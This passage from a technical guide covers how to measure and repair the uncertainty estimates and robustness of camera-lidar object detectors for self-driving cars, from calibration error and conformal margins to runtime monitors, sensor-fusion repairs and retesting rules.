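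Those shares seem low because an image box has four sides. The researchers allowed a 10 per cent miss rate for each side, and in the worst case the four rates add up, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60 per cent. A tester who wants a 90 per cent guarantee for the whole box can allow only a 2.5 per cent miss rate for each side, which widens the margins.

### Measuring confidence calibration

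The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the detections into groups with similar confidence and calculates

ECE = sum over the groups of (share of all detections) × |average confidence − share correct|

| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
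| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.10, so the network's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. The confidence is too high in both groups here, but the ECE would be the same if it were too low by the same amounts.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences are useful. Of these 200 detections, 130 (65 per cent) are correct. A network that gave every box a confidence of 0.65 would have an ECE of zero, but the planner could not use that number to tell real pedestrians from false detections. The tester should also check that correct boxes get higher confidences than wrong ones.

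In detection, the result also depends on what counts as correct. Beemelmanns and colleagues count a box as correct if its centre is within 2 m of the true one. They also use a stricter measure, in which a box 1 m away counts as only half correct. On clean data, their camera detector had an error of 8.6 points by the first measure and 27.2 by the second. Its confidence was a much better guide to whether an object existed than to whether the box was in the right place.

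Neither version includes missed objects, because an object without a box has no confidence score. If fog hides another 50 pedestrians and the detector outputs nothing for them, the ECE in the example stays at 0.10. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only some of the missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a preliminary study of a standard camera detector, found no matching box for 11 to 18 per cent of objects, even after keeping every box with a confidence above 0.001.

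Testers should therefore always report recall alongside the ECE. They can also estimate uncertainty for places instead of objects. *OCCUQ* (2025) does this for networks that divide the surroundings into small blocks and label each one as free or occupied. A region can then have high uncertainty even if the network finds nothing there.

### How confidence holds up under sensor error

Engineers can correct a network's confidence scores after training. They compare the scores with the share of predicted boxes that are correct on labelled data, then fit a curve that maps each score to a corrected one. A score of 0.9 might become 0.75. Isotonic regression, a common choice, fits a curve that never falls as the original score rises.

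Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted such curves on clean nuScenes data, one for each object class. They then applied the corruptions from MultiCorrupt to see whether the correction still worked. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over all corruptions and three severities.

| | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
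| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The correction still helped on corrupted data, but the remaining error was more than twice as large as on clean data for the camera and nearly four times as large for the lidar. A tester who measured confidence calibration only on clean data would have far underestimated the error on corrupted data.

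Calibration depended heavily on the type of sensor error. With isotonic regression, the lidar detector's calibration error was 4.4 points when the scan was thinned out, 6.4 in fog, 8.6 with lost beams and 11.0 when the lidar was misaligned. Misalignment may be the worst case because a slightly rotated scan still looks like an ordinary street, so the detector's confidence doesn't drop even though every box is in the wrong place. For the camera, the error was higher with excessive brightness (9.1) and darkness (8.4) than in fog (5.9).

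The researchers' own method, shown in the last row of the table, measures how closely the network's internal features for an object resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. As the researchers made the images brighter, the features moved steadily further from the training data, so the measure responds to growing sensor error. However, the method improved the average result by only about 0.2 points, and in snow it increased the lidar detector's error from 7.4 to 9.0. It was more useful when the researchers fitted the correction in Boston and tested the camera detector in Singapore, where it cut the error from 5.1 to 3.6.

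Predicted variances for position also became less reliable on corrupted data. The researchers compared the share of objects that should lie within each predicted range with the share that did. After correction, the average gap was 1.7 percentage points on clean data and 3.8 on corrupted data for the camera, and 1.5 and 5.3 for the lidar. These figures cover only objects the detector found.

A tester should plot average confidence and precision against severity and check that they fall together, because averages over three severities can't show when the confidence stops being useful. If precision drops from 80 to 50 per cent while average confidence drops only from 0.80 to 0.75, the network has become overconfident by 25 percentage points.

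Sensor error can also make the predicted probabilities too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the probability that each box is real. In fog, about 17 per cent of the boxes with a predicted probability near 9 per cent were real. A car that ignored every box below 10 per cent would therefore miss more real objects than its engineers intended.

### What a conformal guarantee assumes

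The conformal guarantee requires the labelled objects and the new ones to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability does not depend on their order. This holds if all the objects are sampled at random from the same set of drives, but not if the labelled ones all come from clear days and a new one appears in fog.

Suppose the errors in clear weather are Gaussian and the 90 per cent margin is 0.8 m. If fog doubles the standard deviation of the errors, the software still reports 0.8 m as the 90 per cent margin, but that margin contains only 59 per cent of the true positions.

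Including some foggy scenes in the labelled data doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 95 per cent of objects are in clear weather and the margin contains 94 per cent of those, it needs to contain only 14 per cent of the objects in fog to reach 90 per cent overall.

Taylor and colleagues measured this effect on missed objects. They used a conformal method to choose the highest confidence threshold that would keep the average share of missed objects in an image below 20 per cent. When they chose one threshold for fog, rain, sand and snow together, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog. With a threshold chosen on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night.

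Choosing a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back below 20 per cent, but the detector then produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in the bad-weather photographs and 43 to 117 at night. The night figures would make the object list useless to most planners. The method also requires the car to recognise the conditions it is in, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. A limit of 20 per cent is very loose for a safety requirement, but no threshold could have brought the misses below 11 to 18 per cent, because the detector never found that share of the objects.

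Ries and colleagues also tested their method on a dataset that differed from the detector's training data, and about 70 per cent of the objects still lay inside the widened boxes. They appear to have set the margins using objects from the new dataset too, so the result shows that the method works for a weaker detector when labelled data from the new conditions are available, but not that the guarantee survives a change of conditions without such data.

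A shift can also make the margins too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicted vehicles' paths using margins set on traffic slower than 5 m/s. These margins contained 89.7 per cent of the paths of slow vehicles and 99.8 per cent of those of faster ones, which drive straighter. Margins set on fast traffic would probably be too narrow for slow traffic.

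One remedy is to use the margin for the worst known condition in all conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests this outside driving, on changing mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The worst-case method met its target for every mixture, including some where the standard method missed it, but its prediction sets were far more cautious than necessary. A car using such margins might brake for pedestrians who are safely on the pavement. The method also does not protect against conditions that nobody has recorded.

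### Giving the planner uncertain objects

A good uncertainty estimate makes the car safer only if the rest of the software uses it. Many systems treat every detection above the confidence threshold as certain. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) instead gave the planner a top-down grid in which each detected object appears with a strength equal to its confidence.

The planner was a neural network that learned by imitating an expert driver in the CARLA simulator. The expert received the true objects, while the network received a list that also contained random false objects, or ghosts, mostly with low confidence. Since the expert drove through the ghosts, the network learned how high an object's confidence had to be before it should brake.

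| What the planner received | Average speed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| True objects only | 4.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ghosts, without any confidence | 3.2 m/s | 0% |
| Ghosts, after discarding low confidences | 4.0 m/s | 5% |
| Ghosts, with confidence on the grid | 4.2 m/s | 5% |

Without the confidences, the ghosts made the car drive more slowly and less smoothly. Adding the confidences restored its normal speed and made the driving smoother. It did not reduce collisions, although the percentages suggest only about 40 runs per row, so 5 per cent would be two collisions.

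The researchers also replaced the invented ghosts with the output of a lidar detector. With 32 beams, 10 per cent of runs ended in a collision when the software discarded boxes with confidence below 0.5, compared with 5 per cent when the planner received the confidences. With 64 beams, both figures were 5 per cent. The 32-beam result favours giving the planner the confidences, but the numbers are again too small to be conclusive.

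The design also depends on two assumptions that sensor error can break. Bühler and colleagues assume that the detector finds every important object, so the planner only has to handle ghost objects. They also assume that wrong boxes tend to have lower confidence, and they exclude data so unusual that this is no longer true. A tester should repeat the closed-loop runs with corrupted sensor data, including data from a misaligned lidar, and compare the results with those of a simple threshold.

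### Monitors that predict failure

A runtime monitor is separate software that checks for signs of trouble while the car drives. It can use the whole image, so it doesn't need a box to raise an alarm. *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) describes a monitor built from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. This autoencoder was trained only on images of normal driving, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image is therefore a warning.

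It is difficult to choose how large a difference should trigger the alarm. A common threshold is the value that 95 per cent of normal images stay below. At 12 images a second, the other 5 per cent would produce a false alarm every 1.7 seconds on average. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

Stocco and Tonella retrained the monitor to reduce the false alarms. Their software collects images that triggered an alarm although the car was driving well, and gives more weight to such images in the next round of training. In a simulator where a network steers a car along a track, this greatly reduced the false alarms, and the monitor could still predict failures up to several seconds ahead. Under the earlier assumptions, a car needs about 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, so such a warning could come early enough.

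Retraining the monitor can also introduce errors, because the researchers judge whether the car is driving well partly by the steering network's own uncertainty. If the network is confidently wrong in light fog, the monitor could learn to treat light fog as normal. Testers should therefore rerun the old failures after every monitor update. They should also include familiar-looking scenes in which the detector fails, because an autoencoder measures how unusual an image is, not whether the object list is correct.

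### Linking uncertainty to safety

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) argue in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that research papers often justify uncertainty estimation by its importance for safety but rarely explain the connection. Only a whole vehicle can be safe or unsafe, and a safety engineer can't tell from a confidence of 0.8 which hazard the estimate reduces or by how much. This criticism applies to most of the results above. For example, a fall in calibration error from 7.4 to 7.2 points has no known effect on the number of collisions.

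Aravantinos and Schlicht also offer an answer, which is to treat the uncertainty estimate as a fault detector. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, already has a measure for such detectors, called diagnostic coverage, the share of faults they catch. The tester would proceed as follows:

1. List the faults that matter for the vehicle's safety, such as "pedestrian misplaced by more than 1 m" or "car mistaken for a pedestrian".
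2. Choose an uncertainty threshold for each fault, above which the software raises an alarm.
3. Run the tests and count the faults that raised an alarm and those that did not.
4. Decide what the car should do after an alarm, and whether the remaining faults are rare enough.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 encounters in fog contain a misplaced pedestrian, and the alarm catches 170 of them. The diagnostic coverage is 85 per cent, and faults go undetected in 0.3 per cent of all encounters. If the alarm also goes off in 980 of the 9,800 encounters without a fault, the car slows down unnecessarily in a tenth of them. Engineers can compare these figures with a requirement without having to decide what an uncertainty of 0.8 means.

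Sicking and colleagues extend this reasoning to the choice of method. They start from a requirement for the whole system, work out what the uncertainty estimate must do, and then choose an estimator and the tests for it. For example, a predicted variance alone is a poor choice if the main concern is unfamiliar objects.

This answer is convincing in principle, but both papers propose a procedure and don't measure how well it works on a real car. Its success depends on the list of faults and the test conditions. An alarm based on box confidence can't catch a pedestrian the network didn't draw a box around, so that fault needs a monitor of the whole scene or a second sensor. Diagnostic coverage may also be much lower in fog than in clear weather, so the tester has to measure it separately for each sensor error and severity, and count only alarms that leave the car enough time to react.

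## Repairing the weaknesses and testing again

Before engineers can repair a failure, they have to find its cause, which may be missing data, a misaligned sensor, a fusion design that relies too heavily on one sensor, or a gap in the training data. The quickest way to tell these apart is to replay the failed test and change one thing at a time:

1. Look at the raw data. Count the lidar points on the pedestrian, and ask a person to find the pedestrian in the image. If neither sensor recorded enough, no change to the network will help.
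2. Restore the correct sensor calibration and timestamps. If the pedestrian reappears in the object list, misalignment caused the miss.
3. Run the network with only the camera, then with only the lidar. If it finds the pedestrian with one sensor but not with both, the fault is in the fusion.
4. If the data are complete and aligned and the network still misses the pedestrian, suspect the training data. Train a copy on a few hundred similar scenes and test it on other scenes of the same kind. A clear improvement points to a gap.

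Step 3 is also worth doing on clean data. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested BEVFusion on nuScenes with either the cameras or the lidar removed. BEVFusion's mAP was 66.9 per cent with both sensors, 56.4 with the lidar alone and 1.1 with the cameras alone. The camera-only detector BEVFormer scores 41.7 on the same dataset, so the images contain a lot of information that BEVFusion could not use without the lidar.

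| Result of the replay | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Too little of the pedestrian in any sensor's data | Missing data | Clean or add a sensor, or restrict the ODD |
| Pedestrian reappears with correct calibration | Misaligned sensor | Recalibrate, or add learned alignment for small drift |
| One sensor is enough, but both together are not | Fusion design | Sensor dropout or reliability weighting |
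| Data complete and aligned, pedestrian still missed | Gap in the training data | More recorded, corrupted or generated data |

### Training with damaged or missing data

The most direct repair is to corrupt some of the training data and keep the original labels, so that the network learns to find pedestrians in poor data. The network needs plenty of clean examples too, or its performance in good conditions may suffer. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) corrupted the camera and lidar data independently, each with a probability of 30 per cent. That left 49 per cent of the examples clean and corrupted both sensors in only 9 per cent. Weather corruptions should affect both sensors together in training, just as in testing.

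Generated scenes can add what the recordings lack, such as pedestrians in white clothing, but engineers should check the labels first. If the generator leaves some labeled boxes empty, the network may learn to detect objects that aren't there.

Sensor dropout removes all of one sensor's data from randomly chosen training examples, so that the network cannot depend on that sensor. Narayanan and colleagues trained MambaFusion with a dropout probability of 15 per cent. The network then kept 85 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar.

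Essl and colleagues showed their network every training example three times: with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. The same layers process whichever features are available, and average them when both sensors are present. This raised the mAP from 1.1 to 20.0 with cameras alone and from 56.4 to 64.5 with lidar alone. UniBEV, an existing detector designed for missing sensors, did better with cameras alone (35.0) but worse with lidar alone and with both sensors. However, Essl and colleagues' software skips a sensor only when its data are absent, so images from a muddy camera still get half the weight in the average.

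Song and colleagues began with a visual foundation model called the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that other researchers had already trained on more than 11 million varied images. They corrupted driving images, hid three quarters of each one and trained the model to reconstruct the clean original. They then used the adapted model as a teacher for the lidar network, reducing its influence whenever its own predictions were uncertain.

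### Aligning and weighting the sensors

Learned alignment uses a small network that compares the camera and lidar features and estimates the offset between them. Narayanan and colleagues tested their network by changing the assumed positions and angles of the cameras. The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS) for a partly built version of MambaFusion.

| Camera error | Without alignment | With alignment |
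|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| 0.5 degrees and 5 cm | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| 1 degree and 10 cm | 67.9 | 71.6 |

At 1 degree of misalignment, the version with alignment scores 3.7 points higher, but it already scores 1.6 points higher on clean data, so the gain in tolerance to misalignment is 2.1 points. The alignment network also receives no independent information about which sensor moved, so it can align the two sensors' data in the wrong place.

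Reliability weighting reduces the influence of a sensor where its data are poor. In each grid cell, MambaFusion combines the camera features C and the lidar features L as

fused = (g × C / σ_C² + (1 − g) × L / σ_L²) / (g / σ_C² + (1 − g) / σ_L²)

Here σ_C and σ_L are the standard deviations the network predicts for the two sensors. The network calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, from signs of reliability such as the density of lidar points, the distance and the agreement between camera views. With g = 0.5, σ_C = 2 and σ_L = 1, the camera gets 20 per cent of the weight. If mud raises σ_C to 4, the camera's weight falls to 6 per cent.

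The weighting fails if σ_C stays low while the camera's data get worse. Misalignment is a particular risk because Beemelmanns and colleagues found that, among lidar errors, it gave the least reliable confidences.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) separates the information that camera and lidar share from the information only one of them provides. Features from both sensors pass through a shared encoder, and training penalises any difference between the two results. The encoder therefore learns properties that either sensor can reveal, such as an object's position and size. Two further encoders keep what is specific to each sensor. Three sub-networks, for camera, lidar and both, then process the features, and a small router sets the weight of each one.

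The shared encoder can easily avoid the penalty by outputting zeros for everything. A version trained with only the penalties retained an average of 74.2 per cent of its clean mAP under corruption, down from 77.4 per cent. Requiring the network to detect objects from the shared features alone raised this share to 78.2 per cent, and the complete network reached 81.7 per cent.

### Repairing a detector without retraining it

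A manufacturer that has already tested a detector may not want to retrain it. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, freeze the whole detector and insert small modules just before the fusion stage. Each module calculates

repaired features = original features + scale × correction

The scale starts at zero, so the detector initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only the modules, which add about 0.1 million parameters to a detector with 47.5 million.

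Dong and colleagues put their module after the fusion stage. It has three blocks, for three kinds of damage. One rescales the features when a change such as darkness affects the whole scene. Another estimates how reliable each grid cell is, and learns this from the share of lidar points that survive a corruption. The last fills in the unreliable cells. Adding the blocks to BEVFusion one at a time showed which block helped with which error:

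| mAP | Low light | Lidar with most beams removed |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 58.8 | 12.1 |
| With rescaling | 61.4 | 11.9 |
| With reliability estimate | 61.8 | 14.9 |
| With all three blocks | 63.2 | 17.5 |

Rescaling accounted for more than half of the gain in low light but did not help when beams were missing, so engineers who skipped the diagnosis could easily have added the wrong block.

They also drove a car with one front camera and a 32-beam lidar, and labelled 200 frames. Without further training, the module raised BEVFusion's mAP from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. This is useful evidence from a real car, but 200 frames from a few drives are a small sample.

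### Results from 2026

The number before each arrow is the score of the unrepaired detector. MambaFusion is a new network, so its row uses BEVFusion for comparison. The scores on corrupted data for Ding, Dong, Essl and their colleagues are averages calculated from their published results.

| Method | Test and measure | Clean | Corrupted | Errors in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaFusion (Narayanan and colleagues) | nuScenes-C, mAP | 68.5 → 74.9 | 61.4 → 68.5 | Missing sensors |
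| Decouple and recouple (Ding and colleagues) | Own set based on nuScenes, mAP | 68.5 → 69.5 | 53.0 → 56.8 | None |
| SB-BEVFusion (Essl and colleagues) | Five error types from MultiCorrupt, NDS | 70.3 → 69.7 | 52.7 → 53.2 | Missing sensors |
| Post-fusion module (Dong and colleagues) | Eight severe errors on nuScenes, mAP | 69.2 → 69.5 | 51.5 → 53.9 | The same eight |
| Frozen-detector repair (Thai and colleagues) | KITTI-C, cars only, average precision | 85.9 → 86.0 | 73.7 → 77.0 | Camera and lidar corruptions |
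| Frozen-detector repair (Thai and colleagues) | nuScenes-C, severity 2 only, mAP | 71.2 → 70.7 | 62.2 → 63.2 | Camera and lidar corruptions |

Song and colleagues report an average precision for cars of 86.7 per cent on KITTI with simulated fog and snow, compared with 62.6 per cent for LoGoNet, an older fusion detector. Their earlier method, RoboFusion, also uses SAM. Its largest version scored 88.0 per cent on clean KITTI data and 81.7 per cent on KITTI-C, which is higher than the repaired detector's score in the table.

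MambaFusion leads BEVFusion by 7.1 points on corrupted data and by 6.4 on clean data, so most of its lead on corrupted data comes from being a better detector in general.

The rows mostly can't be compared with each other, even where the errors have the same name. For example, BEVFusion scored 12.1 with a lidar that Dong and colleagues describe as reduced to eight beams, but 55.8 with eight beams in Ding and colleagues' test. Thai and colleagues' nuScenes-C figures cover only severity 2, whereas the usual figures average all five severities.

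Three columns of nuScenes-C do seem to share a protocol, because Narayanan, Dong and their colleagues give the same scores for the older detectors:

| mAP on nuScenes-C | Fog | Snow | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 54.1 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| RoboFusion, largest version | 67.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| MambaFusion | 66.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| BEVFusion with post-fusion module | 67.9 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

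A different method performs best in each column. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that MambaFusion is weaker in snow because snow degrades both sensors at once, so there is no good sensor to weight more heavily.

Essl and colleagues' results show how a relative score can lead to the wrong choice. They prefer averaging the camera and lidar features because this method retained the largest share of its clean score. But taking the larger of the two values at each position gave a higher average NDS on corrupted data, 53.8 against 53.2.

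An average can also obscure a weakness that the repair barely reduces. MoME, the detector that Thai and colleagues repaired on nuScenes, scored 71.2 on clean data and 10.8 with lidar crosstalk. The repair raised the crosstalk score only to 16.3.

### Training on the test

The main trap in this work is to train a network on the same corruptions that the test uses. Ding and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. They limited the lidar's field of view to 120 degrees and compared networks that had trained on complete scans with networks that had trained on limited ones:

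| mAP with a 120-degree field of view | Trained on complete scans | Trained on limited scans |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| Decouple and recouple | 29.6 | 45.2 |

The new design scored 7.6 points higher than BEVFusion when neither had been trained on the error. Training BEVFusion on the error raised its score by 19.5 points with no change to its design. The BEVFusion figure for limited scans comes from another research group, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

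Training on a known error is often the right repair. If a car's lidar covers only 120 degrees, its network should be trained on such scans. But the resulting score is not evidence of how the network would handle errors it wasn't trained on.

Testers have to hold out whole error types and keep similar types together. New images, random seeds or severities aren't enough, because the network has still learned that type of error. Dong and colleagues' module gained 13.8 points in fog, 2.7 in snow and 1.2 in strong sunlight, although its training list included none of the three. The list did include haze on the camera lens and the loss of distant lidar points, which together look a lot like fog. The snow and sunlight results are therefore probably a better guide to how the module would perform on unfamiliar errors.

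A hold-out test could work like this:

1. Group the errors by their effect on the data, for example weather, missing points, random noise and misalignment. Hsiang and Chen's overlap measure can show whether two errors belong together.
2. Train the repair on all groups except one, and test it on that one. Repeat this for each group.
3. Train the final version on every group, since the car will need all the protection it can get. Report the results from step 2 as the evidence about unfamiliar errors.
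4. Keep one more group away from the engineers until the end. If they choose between dozens of versions by their score on a held-out group, they gradually fit the network to that group as well.

With four groups, this takes four extra training runs. That is a lot of training for a complete network but manageable for a small module. Thai and colleagues, for example, trained their module for only six passes through the data.

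### What a repair costs

The clean score usually changes by less than a point, but even a small loss can matter because most driving takes place in good conditions. Suppose a repair raises pedestrian recall by 10 percentage points in fog and lowers it by 0.5 in clear weather. If fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, clear weather makes up the rest, and pedestrians are equally common in both, the gain in fog adds 0.1 points to overall recall and the loss in clear weather subtracts 0.495, so the car misses more pedestrians than before.

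A lower clean score also makes the relative corruption error look better. On nuScenes-C, Thai and colleagues' repair reduced this error from 12.6 to 10.5 per cent. Measured against the original clean score, it would have fallen only to 11.2 per cent, so about a third of the improvement comes from the lower clean score. The repair also lowered the score on 10 of the 21 corruptions, mostly by less than half a point.

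Dong and colleagues' module adds little run time, increasing BEVFusion's processing time from 70.9 to 76.6 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 8 cm in the extra 5.7 milliseconds. The speed of the original detector matters far more. MoME processes about four frames a second on the hardware that Thai and colleagues used. At that rate, a tracker that needs three detections in a row would take almost a second on average to confirm a pedestrian whom the detector finds in 90 per cent of frames. At 12 frames a second, it would take 0.3 seconds.

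### When to leave the network alone

No repair can make a network detect a pedestrian whom none of its sensors recorded. Ding and colleagues found that their network missed every object in areas where severe fog had removed the data from both sensors. Thai and colleagues' modules raised MoME's mAP from 48.2 to 50.5 when the lidar lost part of its field of view, but did not help when the lidar failed completely.

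When a sensor is dirty, cleaning it is better than training the network on muddy images. A washer can restore the whole image, whereas the trained network still has to infer what is behind the mud. When a sensor has moved permanently, recalibration is better than learned alignment. With a camera error of 0.5 degrees, MambaFusion's alignment still left a loss of 1.4 points, which correct calibration would avoid. These repairs leave the network unchanged, but the tester has to check that the car detects the dirt or the misalignment in time.

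Restricting the ODD makes sense when missing information cannot be restored, as in dense fog. If the network detects pedestrians reliably only up to 12 m away even after the best available repair, the earlier stopping formula gives a top speed of 34 km/h on a dry road. The manufacturer can limit the car to that speed in such fog or exclude the fog from the ODD. Both options require a monitor that recognises the fog, and a car already on the road needs a safe way to stop when the fog appears.

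### Rules for retesting

- **Record exactly what changed.** Save the versions of the network and software, the sensor calibration, the thresholds and the random seeds. If engineers change the network and the confidence threshold together, test each change separately as well.
- **Repeat the original failure and its neighbours.** Run the failed test with new random seeds, then vary the speed, distance, light and severity. A repair that works only in the original scene has not removed the weakness.
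- **Rerun everything the old version passed.** Include the clean data and all failures from earlier repairs, and compare the results object by object. Suppose the new version finds 30 pedestrians that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one found. The net gain is 18, but the tester should look at all 12 new misses.
- **Check whether the gain could be chance.** Divide the net gain by the square root of the number of results that changed. Here that is 18 / √42, or 2.8, and a value above 2 is unlikely to be chance if the results are independent. With 16 gains and 10 losses it would be only 1.2.
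- **Use new scenarios for the final result.** Once engineers have used a failure to repair the network, it belongs to the training material. It can show that the repair worked, but it can't help to estimate a failure rate.
- **Search again from the beginning.** Give the search the same computing time as before, and don't start only from the old failures.
- **Update everything that depends on the network.** This includes the confidence correction, the conformal margins, the perception error model, the runtime monitor and the check of simulated against real data. Then repeat the closed-loop tests, because the planner will receive different errors.
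- **Start counting again.** If the old version passed 3,000 independent tests, those passes say nothing certain about the new one. This also applies to a frozen detector with an added module, because the module changes the object list.
- **Limit the number of attempts.** If an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 64 per cent. The tester should therefore keep a fresh set of tests for the version that the engineers finally choose, and run it once.
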